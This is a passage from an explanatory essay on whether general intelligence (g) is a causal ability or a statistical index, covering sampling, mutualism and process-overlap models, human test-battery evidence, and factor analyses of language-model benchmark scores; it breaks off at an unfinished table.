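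In real batteries, one broad ability, fluid reasoning, may be impossible to separate from *g*. In *More than "just 1 g"?*, Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) cite a large study of several batteries in which fluid reasoning had no reliable variance of its own once *g* was taken into account. Yet single tests of vocabulary and knowledge usually have higher loadings on *g* than single tests of fluid reasoning. This is possible because a test's loading on *g* is its loading on the broad ability multiplied by that ability's loading on *g*. For example, if fluid reasoning has a loading of 1.0 on *g* and its tests have loadings of 0.6 on fluid reasoning, those tests have loadings of 0.60 on *g*. If knowledge has a loading of 0.85 on *g* and its tests have loadings of 0.8 on knowledge, those tests have loadings of 0.68 on *g*.

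If *g* and fluid reasoning are the same thing, then general intelligence is one of the specific abilities, so it can't be a set that contains the others.

### An index calculated from the scores

A reflective variable causes the scores from which researchers infer it, as a fever causes a high thermometer reading. A formative variable is made from the scores and doesn't cause them. A price index is formative because it rises when bread and rent prices rise but doesn't cause those increases. Sarraf and colleagues use this distinction to sort theories of *g*. Theories of intelligence that don't include a general ability all treat *g* as formative.

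Kovacs and Conway (2019) propose reading IQ as an index of specific abilities rather than a sign of an underlying general ability. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) similarly argue in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* that *g* may be "an index variable without a causal role", in which case looking for its basis in the brain or the genes is pointless, though working memory and other components may well have a basis in the brain.

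Shalizi illustrates an index with a data set of ten car attributes. The leading factor was positively related to price, engine size, weight, length and horsepower, and negatively to gas mileage, so it showed whether a car was bigger or smaller than average. The factor is a useful summary, but no one would expect to find a part of the car that causes it.

An index contains the specific abilities the way a sum contains its terms, so a person with a high index can still lack one of them. If each of six tests is marked out of 10, someone who scores 10 on five tests and zero on the sixth has a total of 50 out of 60. Only a nearly perfect total guarantees a reasonable score on every test. A total of 54, for instance, guarantees at least 4 on each.

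### A general factor without a general ability

A general factor can arise without a general ability, so its existence does not rule out the index view. In Godfrey Thomson's sampling model, each test draws a random sample from a pool of small mental elements, and the samples for different tests overlap. The elements are independent, so strength in one does not make strength in another more likely. A test's score is the sum of the elements it draws.

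Suppose there are 1,000 elements, of which a number series test uses 640 and a vocabulary test uses 360. On average they have 0.64 × 0.36 × 1,000 of them in common, which is about 230. The correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

correlation = 230 ÷ √(640 × 360) = 0.48

The number of elements cancels out, as Tredoux (2025) shows in *A Gaggle of g's*, a comment on the dispute between Thomson and Spearman. This leaves

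correlation of A and B = √(share used by A × share used by B)

The same two tests had this correlation earlier, when their loadings on a general factor were 0.8 and 0.6. The square root of each test's share acts as its loading, so a single general factor fits the expected correlations perfectly, whatever the shares are.

In this model, the superset claim is true of the pool, because the pool contains every element that a test uses. A person's total over all 1,000 elements correlates with the number series score at √0.64, or 0.8, which is the test's loading. But no single capacity makes a person good at everything. The total is high when many unrelated elements happen to be strong.

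The model can produce ability classes too. Suppose verbal tests draw on one region of 1,000 elements and spatial tests on another, and the two regions share 500 elements. Each test uses a random 600 elements from its region. Two verbal tests then share about 360 elements, and a verbal and a spatial test share about 180. Dividing by 600 gives correlations of 0.60 and 0.30, as in the six-test example. Factor analysis would attribute 30% of each test's variance to a general factor, although all six tests share only about 23 elements, or 4% of those in any one test.

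Correlations alone can't distinguish Spearman's account from Thomson's. In *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary fitted a modern version of Thomson's model and found it statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, although the two imply very different things about how the brain works. In later notes, *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, Shalizi suggests looking instead at how people's expected scores are arranged. If one factor determines those scores on six tests, they lie along a line in six-dimensional space, whereas sampling from many elements seems to impose no such limit. Shalizi offers this only as an idea for future work, and random error in real scores would blur the difference.

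Tredoux, who sides with Spearman, replies that Thomson's elements are general intelligence "sliced and diced into pieces". In Thomson's original version, any element can help with any test, and each test has a fixed share of the elements, much as it has a fixed loading in Spearman's model. Without those assumptions there would be no correlations to explain. Tredoux's description is fair to the mathematics, but it changes the meaning of "general intelligence" from a single capacity to a collection. Tredoux's stronger objection is that solving a problem with several interdependent steps requires some way of assigning elements to the right steps and combining their results, which Thomson never described.

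The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised three objections to the sampling model. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, although a narrow test should use few elements. Some tests that seem unrelated correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards, which seem alike, correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes harms one ability and spares the others, but the sampling model predicts a more general loss. The last objection is weaker against the version with regions, because damage to a region that only spatial tests use would not affect verbal tests.

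Shalizi did not propose the sampling model as a realistic account of thought. A critic quotes this caveat in a LessWrong post about the essay and says Shalizi's case would be more compelling with a psychologically believable theory that fitted the data and contained nothing like *g*. Two later theories are attempts to provide one.

### Abilities that help one another grow

In the theory of mutualism, abilities correlate because each helps the others to develop. A better short-term memory makes it easier to learn strategies for solving problems, for example, and better strategies make memory more efficient. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, adapted a model that biologists use for species that benefit one another. The growth of each ability *x* follows the equation

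dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other abilities. The number aᵢ is the speed of growth. Kᵢ is the level the ability would reach alone, which depends on such things as the size and speed of the brain systems involved. Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help that ability j gives to ability i. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

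so that every ability ends at its own limit plus a contribution from each of the others.

In simulations of 1,000 people with 16 abilities, the correlations between abilities were close to zero when the abilities' limits were independent and the abilities did not help one another. When the limits correlated at 0.5, as they would if they depended on a general resource, the abilities also correlated at about 0.5 and one factor fitted the data. When the limits were independent but every ability helped every other with a strength of 0.05, the correlations were again about 0.5 and one factor again fitted the data.

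According to the equation, with 16 abilities and strengths of 0.05, each ability ends at (its own limit + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 limits) ÷ 1.05. The shared sum makes any two abilities correlate at 0.51, even though their limits are unrelated. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that this sum is not a common cause of the usual kind. One person's sum may be high because of exceptional memory, another's because of exceptional language ability, and a third's because no limit is especially low.

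Mutualism also produces classes if some abilities help each other more than others do. In a further simulation, the 16 abilities formed four groups, and the strength of the help was 0.08 within a group and 0.02 between groups. Models with one, two or three factors did not fit, while a model with four correlated factors and a general factor above them fitted well. Solving the equation with these strengths gives correlations of about 0.25 within groups and 0.12 between them, the same ratio as in the six-test example. If the help between groups were close to zero, the classes would become almost independent and the general factor would nearly vanish.

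Under mutualism, part of each ability's final level comes from the other abilities, so each contains something of the others, and nothing separate contains them all. The simulations show that mutual help can produce the observed pattern, but not that real abilities help one another this much, because the researchers chose the strengths of these effects rather than estimating them from data on people.

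### Processes that many tests share

Process overlap theory (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) keeps Thomson's idea that tests overlap but replaces his uniform elements with two kinds of mental process. Domain-general processes, mainly the executive attention processes that control what a person concentrates on, help with any content, while domain-specific processes help only with, say, verbal or spatial material. As Burgoyne and colleagues (2022) explain the theory, all tests correlate because they draw on the same pool of domain-general processes. Only tests of the same ability also share domain-specific processes, so they correlate more strongly and form a class.

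Kovacs and Conway also simulated test scores from a model of this kind, which has no single general ability, and found that a higher-order model with a general factor fitted the simulated scores. They concluded that finding *g* in a test battery does not imply that *g* affects performance.

Defenders of *g* can answer that a pool of attention processes used in every test is close to a general ability. Gottfredson (2016), replying to Kovacs and Conway, says in the title that their theory "Amplifies, Not Opposes" *g* theory. The difference between the two positions depends on whether people who are strong in one domain-general process tend to be strong in the others. If so, the pool and *g* differ little in practice. If the processes vary independently, two people with the same *g* score can have different strengths, and training one process may not change the others.

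Sarraf and colleagues defend a causal *g* by proposing two kinds of *g*. The first is a real cause of performance on fluid reasoning tests, which they identify with working memory, control of attention and abstract reasoning. The second is formative, meaning that it is formed from knowledge test scores and sums up the effects of many processes. They found some support in four large genetic studies, where the direct genetic paths expected of a formative *g* were stronger for knowledge tests than for fluid tests, but they describe the effect as weak. Their causal *g* covers only some abilities, so their proposal does not support a *g* that contains them all.

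### Differences between people and abilities within one person

All these models explain why some people do better than others, but they do not directly describe how one person's abilities work together. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) traces this gap to an old division in psychology between research on how thinking works in general and research on how people differ.

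Two abilities can be positively correlated across people but negatively correlated within each person. In a group of typists, the faster ones usually make fewer mistakes because they have had more practice. But when any one of them speeds up, they make more mistakes.

Jensen made a related point in defending *g*. Psychologists can study a mental process in a single person, as Hermann Ebbinghaus did by testing his own memory, but *g* exists only across a group. Jensen therefore thought it a mistake to regard *g* as a psychological process, and called it a "distillate" of what individual differences on all mental tests have in common. He still considered it "inescapable" that some general property of the brain, such as the number of neurons or the speed of their signals, underlay the correlations.

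Testing the same people many times can show whether abilities also vary together within a person. Gignac and Szodorai describe an experiment by Schmiedek and colleagues in which 101 people took nine tests of working memory, processing speed and memory for events on 100 occasions over six months. After setting aside the general improvement with practice, the researchers found that a person's scores tended to rise and fall together from one occasion to the next, especially for working memory and memory for events. These correlations were weaker than the correlations across people.

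Gignac and Szodorai think this makes a common basis for different abilities more plausible. But a bad night's sleep or a lack of interest on the day could also lower several of a person's scores at once, even if neither is the reason some people are generally more able than others. The nine tests also covered too few abilities to measure *g* well, as Gignac and Szodorai acknowledge.

### The dispute over *g* and AI

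Gignac and Szodorai want AI researchers to use "general intelligence" as psychologists do. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the shared variance in AI systems' performance, which appears as positive correlations across a wide range of tasks. They object to defining AGI as human-level intelligence because *g* appears at every level of human ability, and researchers have also found general factors in dogs, deer and orangutans. They think definitions based on breadth describe intelligence but leave out what makes it general.

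Researchers can test this proposal by giving many kinds of task to many AI systems. Oddly, it also implies that a group of very weak systems could show AGI, while one outstanding system could not show it alone. To learn what that system can do, evaluators would still have to measure its abilities one by one.

Krakauer agrees that general intelligence, as psychologists use the term, describes correlations between abilities "and not simply the number of abilities". Krakauer also distinguishes, much as McGrew does, between the statistical factor and whatever might cause it, and suggests that "Dimension of Intelligence" may be a more useful term. Human and artificial systems could then be competent in different regions of a space of abilities without sharing one scale.

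Some AI researchers reply that the question to study is why humans can learn engineering, mathematics and navigation when chimpanzees can't, despite having similar brains, rather than why people differ from one another. Whatever produces this capacity is present in nearly every human. A trait that does not vary can't contribute to a correlation, so *g* could miss the most important part of general intelligence. For instance, almost every child learns a language, so the basic capacity to do so explains little of the variation in vocabulary scores, although nobody could take the test without it.

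This argument is sound for *g* among humans. It is weaker for AI systems, which differ from one another far more than people do, so a capacity that only some of them have would show up in the correlations between their abilities. The comparison between species also leaves open whether the human advantage comes from one mechanism or from many improvements that accumulated together.

Serpico and Frixione (2018), in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, distinguish two aims in AI. Some researchers want a system that behaves as intelligently as a human, by whatever means, while others want to reproduce the mechanisms of human intelligence. Serpico and Frixione advise the second group not to rely on *g*, because neuroscientists have not found a single general mechanism in the brain and many of their theories explain intelligence without one. A system built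 around such a mechanism might resemble the human mind less than a specialised program does.

They allow that *g* as measured by IQ tests might help researchers concerned only with behaviour to evaluate a system. This is hard to reconcile with their own observation that psychometric *g* is a property of a population. An IQ score places a system among the people who took the test, and the score's link to *g* depends on how those people's abilities correlate. A machine with a very different pattern of abilities could get the same score for other reasons.

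### Generality in a single system

Generality can also be defined without comparing systems. One measure arranges tasks by difficulty, h, and records the share of tasks that a system solves at each level, ψ(h). The area under this curve is the system's capability, Ψ. The measure also uses H, the average difficulty of the tasks that the system solves. Generality is then

generality = 1 ÷ √(Ψ × (2H − Ψ))

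If a system solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, the expression under the root is zero and generality is infinite.

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One system solves every task up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder. Its capability is 5 and the average difficulty of its successes is 2.5, so its generality is infinite. A second system solves the verbal tasks at every difficulty but none of the spatial ones, which make up half of the tasks. Its capability is also 5, but the average difficulty of its successes is 5, so its generality is 1 ÷ √(5 × 5), or 0.2. The measure detects the missing class without anyone sorting the tasks into verbal and spatial. A third system that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder is less capable than the other two but as general as the first.

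One measure of generality is close to the coverage meaning of general intelligence, but it ties the required level to difficulty. A perfectly general system has every ability up to a certain difficulty, so the superset claim holds only up to that difficulty. When researchers applied the measure to humans, other animals and AI systems, they found that some very specialised systems were highly capable and some systems of low capability were quite general.

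A system's measured generality depends on how researchers compare difficulty across tasks, for example, whether they rate a given mental rotation as hard as a given analogy. They can estimate difficulty from features of the task, such as its length or the amount of memory it requires, or from how many people or systems fail it. The second method makes the measure depend on a population again, which it was meant to avoid.

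## Evidence from human test batteries

Psychologists have collected test scores for more than a century, and the data support both a general factor and narrower ability classes. They disagree about how many classes there are and how much the classes add to the general factor.

### How strongly tests correlate

By a common rule of thumb, two ability tests with quite different content correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in test scores. Kyllonen gives a wider range, 30 to 70%, for the general factor's share of the variance in a single test.

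The size of the correlations between abilities depends partly on how much testing goes into each score. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* (Niileksela, Hajovsky and colleagues, 2026) collects 47,231 correlations between subtests, the short tests that make up a battery, from the manuals of 122 test batteries. For twelve narrow abilities, such as vocabulary and visual memory, the correlations average about 0.40. *A Meta-Analysis of the Correlations Among Broad Intelligences* (Bryan and Mayer, 2020) combines 60 articles that mainly compared broad abilities, and finds an average of between 0.52 and 0.66, depending on the statistical model. Measurement error can explain much of the gap. If two subtests correlate at 0.40 and each has a reliability of 0.8, Spearman's correction for measurement error raises the correlation to 0.50.

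Some kinds of test depend on the general factor much more than others. Hajovsky, Niileksela and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Consensus Model of Cognitive–Reading Achievement Relations Using Meta-Structural Equation Modeling*, used data on 196,704 people from 137 batteries to estimate how strongly a typical subtest of each broad ability loads on *g*:

| Broad ability | Loading on *g* | Share of variance due to *g* |
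|---|---|---|
| Comprehension-knowledge | 0.70 | 49% |
| Fluid reasoning | 0.64 | 41% |
| Auditory processing | 0.59 | 35% |
| Short-term working memory | 0.59 | 35% |
| Visual processing | 0.56 | 31% |
| Long-term storage | 0.56 | 31% |
| Processing speed | 0.47 | 22% |
| Retrieval fluency | 0.43 | 18% |

The general factor's share of variance averages 33%, which is below the rule of thumb. Some higher estimates may come from using the first principal component, which overstates this share.

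Carroll's reanalysis of some 460 data sets remains the main evidence that the hierarchy is not specific to a few batteries. Although many researchers had chosen the tests for different purposes, the results fitted one hierarchy, in which each broad ability covered 4 to 14 narrow ones. But Carroll also wrote that the general factor in any data set depends on which tests it includes.

### Whether every battery has the same general factor

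John Horn thought this dependence on the choice of tests was a serious problem. If each battery has its own *g*, the factor reflects test developers' decisions as much as anything in people's minds.

Early studies compared different ways of extracting *g* from the same scores. In 1991, Ree and Earles found that the resulting estimates correlated at between 0.93 and 0.999. They pointed out that this was almost bound to happen, because any two weighted sums of the same positively correlated scores correlate strongly if all the weights are positive.

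*Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) compared three batteries of ability tests. Its 436 participants, aged 18 to 79, were mostly twins who had grown up apart, along with their spouses and relatives. Each spent a week taking psychological and medical tests, including 42 ability tests from the three batteries. Separate teams had developed the batteries, which had no tasks in common. One battery emphasised inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, and another emphasised patterns and nonverbal reasoning. In the third, the Wechsler test, people mostly had to produce answers rather than choose them.

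The researchers fitted a separate general factor to each battery and estimated the correlations between the three factors, which were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. Because these correlations are between factors, they are free of the random error in the scores. If two batteries have the same *g*, the correlation between a test from one and a test from the other should equal the product of the two tests' loadings on *g*, as it does for tests within one battery, unless the tests also share a narrower ability.

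Johnson and other co-workers repeated the comparison in *Still just 1 g* (2008), with 500 Dutch seamen of similar age and five batteries that included few verbal tests and many tests of perception and dexterity. Nearly all the general factors correlated at 0.95 or more. The exceptions, the lowest of which was 0.77, involved the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four very similar reasoning tasks. A general factor from such a narrow set of tasks also contains whatever is specific to those tasks. *Are the General Factors From Different Child and Adolescent Intelligence Tests the Same?* (2013) also reports strong correlations between general factors, in five samples of children who took at least two of six intelligence tests.

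These results answer Horn's objection for batteries that are broad enough, but they don't show that *g* has a single cause. Thomson's sampling model, which has no general ability, also predicts a correlation of nearly 1 between the general factors of two broad batteries, because the correlation between any two tests follows the same product rule whether or not they belong to the same battery.

Two batteries that measure the same *g* can still give one person different IQs. Suppose the total score on each battery correlates at 0.95 with *g*, and the batteries share nothing else. The two totals then correlate at 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15, about three people in ten would get scores at least seven points apart.

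### Evidence that the classes are distinct

Johnson and colleagues also tried a model with a general factor for each battery but no group factors, and it fitted their data much worse. Even with group factors inside each battery, some tests in different batteries correlated more than *g* could explain. The extra correlations came from six abilities: numerical facility, shape perception, memory span, processing speed, verbal facility and word knowledge. Since these abilities appeared in batteries by different developers, the variation in scores that *g* doesn't explain is not all random error.

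The test manuals give broader evidence. Niileksela and colleagues found that subtests of each broad ability correlated most strongly, on average, with other subtests of the same ability. Averaging their results for the narrow abilities within four broad ones gives this table:

| | Knowledge | Fluid reasoning | Working memory | Visual processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.55 | | | |
| Fluid reasoning | 0.43 | 0.50 | | |
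| Working memory | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.39 | |
| Visual processing | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The classes are much less separate here than the verbal and spatial classes in the earlier example, where the correlation was 0.60 within classes and 0.30 between them. Knowledge and fluid reasoning have a heterotrait-monotrait ratio of 0.43 ÷ √(0.55 × 0.50), or about 0.82, just under the usual cut-offs. The ratio for visual processing and fluid reasoning is about 0.98, which is weak evidence by itself because it comes from a single pair of narrow abilities. But Hajovsky and colleagues, whose data come from the same growing collection of manuals, found that visual subtests of all kinds correlated at 0.44 both with fluid reasoning subtests and with one another.

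Even these modest differences may be overestimates. Before calculating anything, experts sorted the subtests into CHC classes and left out those that seemed to measure more than one ability, which makes the classes look more distinct. For example, they excluded the Wechsler arithmetic test, in which people solve spoken word problems in their heads, because it depends on working memory, reasoning and language comprehension.

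Kyllonen notes that fluid and crystallised ability can correlate strongly, but fluid ability peaks earlier in life. If they were one ability, they would rise and fall together. They can still correlate strongly among people of the same age, because a correlation doesn't depend on the group's average. Some of the apparent difference may come from schooling, since today's 70-year-olds and 20-year-olds went to different schools, but that can't easily explain why the two abilities change differently when researchers follow the same people over time.

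### What specific abilities predict

If *g* were the only thing that mattered for success at school, tests with higher loadings on *g* would be the better predictors of every school subject. The two meta-analyses of test manuals found a more varied pattern. The numbers below show how much better, in standard deviations, a person would be expected to do on each skill if one ability were a standard deviation higher and the other broad abilities stayed the same:

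| Skill | Knowledge | Fluid reasoning | Auditory processing | Processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, simple arithmetic | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Solving mathematical problems | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Reading nonsense words aloud | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Understanding a text | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Knowledge tests have the highest loadings on *g* but hardly help predict quick arithmetic. The best predictor of quick arithmetic is processing speed, which has one of the lowest loadings on *g*.

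Part of this pattern reflects similar test content. People who work fast do better on tests of both quick arithmetic and processing speed, and vocabulary helps with understanding a text almost by definition. When Niileksela and colleagues studied narrow abilities, quantitative reasoning at first seemed to be a powerful predictor of every mathematical skill. They removed it as a predictor because many of its tests already required some mathematics.

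These models also can't show how much the broad abilities explain beyond *g*, because they assume that *g* affects school skills only through those abilities. A 2018 meta-analysis by Zaboski, Kranzler and Gage, which Hajovsky and colleagues summarise, removed the effects of *g* first. In 25 studies, *g* accounted for about 54% of the variance in achievement. Knowledge was the only broad ability that consistently added to what *g* explained. After the adjustment, it correlated 0.45 with both basic reading and reading comprehension. The next highest correlations with basic reading were 0.34 for auditory processing and 0.28 for short-term memory. The corresponding figures for reading comprehension were only 0.18 and 0.16.

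Specific abilities therefore improve predictions of some outcomes beyond what *g* provides, but they usually contribute much less than *g* does. The gains are clearest for outcomes that resemble the ability tests.

### How much a broad score adds

Psychologists who test schoolchildren often interpret a profile of broad-ability scores, for example to explain why a child struggles with reading. Gary Canivez and other critics of CHC object that these scores measure mostly *g*. In their analyses of commercial tests, most of the broad abilities explain little of the reliable variance in scores beyond what *g* explains.

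The averages from the test manuals show how this happens. Subtests of different classes correlate at about 0.37 and those of the same class at about 0.48. If all subtests depend equally on *g*, it accounts for 37% of the variance in each one, and the broad ability adds another 11%. The other 52% belongs to the single subtest or is random error. Adding up several subtests of one broad ability changes these shares:

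| Source of variance | One subtest | Sum of two | Sum of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g* | 37% | 50% | 63% |
| The broad ability, apart from *g* | 11% | 15% | 19% |
| Single subtests, including error | 52% | 35% | 18% |

Adding subtests makes the score more reliable, but it mostly increases the share of the score's variance due to *g*. The broad ability's own share can't exceed 0.11 ÷ 0.48, or 23%, no matter how many subtests a psychologist adds. People with a low working memory score therefore often score low on everything, and a gap between two broad scores may be due largely to the particular subtests used.

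Kyllonen reports further criticisms from a 2019 special issue of the journal *Applied Measurement in Education*. The critics argued that CHC includes too many abilities with too little justification, and that researchers should confirm them with tests other than the commercial batteries tied to the theory. They also objected to combining fact retrieval with the production of new ideas, since only the second is usually considered creative. The number of abilities has continued to grow. According to *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age*, a recent version of CHC has 17 broad abilities, three of them unconfirmed, and leading CHC researchers think the evidence may support as many as 20.

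One reply from CHC's defenders is that *g* influences working memory in the higher-order model, so the part of working memory due to *g* is still working memory, and removing it leaves only part of the ability. A teacher who wants to know how many instructions a child can remember needs a measure of the whole ability, whatever its causes.

Another reply is that the classes reappear when researchers combine batteries from different publishers. In an analysis of six intelligence tests and nearly 4,000 young people, 65 of the 66 subtests fell under the broad ability to which earlier CHC research had assigned them. Defenders also note that the broad abilities predict reading and mathematics in different patterns. Niileksela and colleagues argue that a single mathematics score can't show whether a child's difficulty lies in concepts, procedures or speed, and they recommend brief tests of several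 broad abilities to help identify the cause.

Later versions of CHC separate learning and storing information in long-term memory from retrieving it fluently. Hajovsky and colleagues found that retrieval fluency and processing speed each helped predict how fast people read words, and they take this as evidence that the two are different abilities even though both involve speed. This does not fully answer the objection about creativity, because recalling familiar names and thinking of new uses for an object can both still count as fluent retrieval.

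The replies give good reasons to believe that the classes exist, but they don't answer the criticism of individual profiles. A class can be clear in data from thousands of people even if two or three subtests measure its distinct part too poorly to explain one child's difficulties.

### Whether fluid reasoning is *g*

CHC would lose one of its best-known broad abilities if fluid reasoning turned out to be the same as *g*. Kyllonen describes the two as identical or nearly so, and the large multi-battery study that Sarraf and colleagues cite could not distinguish them statistically. That result does not prove they are identical. If fluid reasoning's true loading on *g* were 0.95, about 10% of its variance would be independent of *g*.

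The group factor closest to *g* can vary between test batteries. In the Minnesota data, it was numerical reasoning in one battery, pattern recognition in another and verbal comprehension in the Wechsler test, although the general factors from the three batteries were practically the same. Vocabulary tests had loadings of 0.81 or 0.82 on *g*, compared with 0.67 for Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of fluid reasoning that many psychologists regard as the best single measure of *g*.

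Raymond Cattell's investment theory could explain why vocabulary tests load highly on *g*. According to the theory, people use their fluid reasoning to acquire knowledge, so a large vocabulary reflects good reasoning in the past. On this view, *g* can be fluid reasoning even though knowledge tests measure *g* well. But Sarraf and colleagues point out that perhaps the most thorough test of the theory, by Ferrer and McArdle in 2004, did not support it. Defenders reply that schooling and other influences also shape knowledge, which would hide part of the effect.

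Researchers who equate fluid reasoning with *g* often explain both by working memory. Ackerman, Beier and Boyle (2005), in *Working Memory and Intelligence*, combined 86 samples and estimated a correlation of 0.48 between working memory and *g* after correcting for measurement error. That is far too low for the two to be the same, though working memory may still contribute to fluid reasoning.

### A rival hierarchy

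Wendy Johnson and Thomas Bouchard proposed a different hierarchy in 2005, based on the work of the British psychologist Philip Vernon. It has *g* at the top, then three broad abilities (verbal, perceptual and image rotation), about nine narrower abilities, and many primary abilities at the bottom. The model is called *g*-VPR, after *g* and the three broad abilities.

*g*-VPR differs from CHC mainly in how it treats reasoning. CHC puts fluid reasoning in its own class. *g*-VPR gives more weight to a problem's content, so it groups reasoning with words mainly with other verbal tasks and reasoning with shapes mainly with perceptual tasks. This grouping makes it easier to explain why visual processing and fluid reasoning subtests correlate strongly, since many fluid reasoning tests use shapes.

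The rival model, *g*-VPR, has fitted several data sets better than CHC. Kyllonen thinks a slightly better fit to a few data sets is not enough reason to replace CHC. Johnson later made a similar concession, writing in 2018 that *g*-VPR had not identified the real divisions among abilities any better than Carroll's model had, because factor analysis only gives back what researchers put into it and no task measures just one ability.

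The Minnesota batteries show that an ability class can't appear as a factor unless a battery has enough tests of it. The Hawaii Battery, which emphasised patterns, had only two mainly verbal tests, and the analysis found no verbal factor. Vocabulary ended up in a logical reasoning factor with Raven's matrices and arithmetic. The Comprehensive Ability Battery had only one clearly spatial test, so it produced no separate spatial factor.

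### Weaker correlations among more able people

Spearman proposed in 1927 that ability tests correlate less strongly among more able people, which psychologists call his law of diminishing returns. *Spearman's law of diminishing returns* (Blum and Holling, 2017) combined 408 studies from 106 articles published over a century. The average correlation between tests and their average loading on *g* both fell as ability rose, and the effect was nearly constant over that period. The share of variance that *g* explains therefore differs between groups of people.

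This finding could be an artefact of the groups and tests researchers chose. Fogarty and Stankov (1995), in *Challenging the "Law of Diminishing Returns"*, objected that supporting studies tended to compare people of very low ability (IQs below 78) with everyone else, using tests that hardly distinguished among the more able. When most of a group scores near a test's maximum, the narrow spread of scores lowers the test's correlations with other tests.

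Even well-chosen tests can correlate less strongly in one group than in another because the first group varies less in *g*. Suppose two tests each have a loading of 0.7 on *g*, so they correlate at 0.49. In a group with half the usual variance in *g*, the correlation falls to (0.49 × 0.5) ÷ (0.49 × 0.5 + 0.51), or 0.32, although the tests depend on *g* as before. A sound comparison of groups has to allow for differences in their variance in *g*.

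Later research with more careful methods has mostly supported Spearman's law of diminishing returns. *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022) reviews 51 methodologically sound studies with 264,300 participants. Most of the results supported the law in children and adults, and the effects were large enough to matter in practice. However, an analysis of Wechsler data from several countries found no such effect.

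Moritz Breit and colleagues examined Wechsler scores from 4,129 Germans aged from two to nearly ninety. According to *Why a single IQ score may not capture your true brainpower* (Petrova, 2026), they found that abilities correlated less strongly among more able people at every age, and that this effect grew sharply between the middle teens and the late twenties. They suggest that psychologists use wider margins of error for the IQs of highly able people.

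Age has a less consistent effect. Blum and Holling found that loadings on *g* increase with age. In the German data, *g* weakened in early childhood, strengthened from about age eight into early adulthood, and weakened again from the thirties to about sixty. The 2022 review found support for stronger links between abilities in older adults, but not for the old idea that abilities become more distinct as children grow up.

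### Abilities that nearly everyone has

All these studies compare people who have almost every basic ability to some degree. The two meta-analyses of test manuals excluded samples of people with clinical diagnoses, partly because they could distort the correlations. Test developers also choose items on which people differ. Sarraf and colleagues note that reasoning test items that too many people fail are of little use for measurement, and the same is true of items that everyone gets right.

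For example, if 35% of the variance in scores on a test of repeating digits is due to *g*, then *g* explains 35% of the differences in people's memory spans, not 35% of what a person needs to remember digits at all.

For the same reason, a correlation of 0.43 between knowledge and reasoning tests doesn't show whether a mind could acquire a large vocabulary without being able to reason. To find out whether one ability needs another, researchers have to study cases where one is missing, such as people who have lost a single ability through brain damage.

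## Evidence from AI benchmark scores

Researchers can look for ability classes in AI systems with the methods psychologists use on people, using AI models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets developers compare models. Most models studied so far are large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and can then answer questions or write programs.

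The data form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Researchers calculate the correlation between every pair of columns and fit factors to the results.

The comparison with people is imperfect because many models in public rankings are near-copies of others. Anyone can take a published model, train it a little more or merge it with another, and submit the result. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Cartography* that these near-copies make results look more precise than they are and skew the estimated structure of abilities towards the model families with the most copies.

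AI models don't get tired, so researchers can give them thousands of questions and get scores with much less random error than human scores.

### Early results: three factors or one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks. The models were released between 2020 and early 2023. The correlations between tasks were mostly positive and averaged 0.56. They were generally strongest between tasks that one of the researchers, a cognitive scientist, had labelled as needing the same ability.

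The researchers kept three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). The factors accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43. Reasoning and language modelling correlated at only 0.22.

This result is tentative. The factor model fitted poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70, when researchers usually want at least 0.95. The two largest InstructGPT models scored 3.6 and 3.1 standard deviations above average on the reasoning factor, and no other model scored much above 1, so the factor mostly separates two models from the other 27. A second analysis with Bayesian methods, which work better with small samples, produced nearly the same three groups, but it used the same 29 models.

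Some tasks also had unexpected loadings. Detecting toxic comments, which the researchers had labelled as comprehension, loaded 0.83 on the reasoning factor, while two deductive reasoning tasks loaded only 0.40 and 0.28. Three of the four main language modelling tasks shared a scoring method, based on how well the model predicted each piece of text, so the language modelling factor could partly reflect that method. But models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning and lower on language modelling, which suggests that the two abilities can vary separately.

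Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used far more models. They started with 3,862 from Hugging Face, where developers share AI models, and removed near-duplicates by comparing scores, names and sizes, which left 591. Two larger samples, of 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave very similar results.

Researchers chose twelve tests, three for each of four CHC classes: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and domain-specific knowledge. All the tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. The researchers expected a general factor above the four classes, but a model with this structure gave impossible results, including negative variances.

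Averaging their published correlations within and between the four classes helps to explain the failure:

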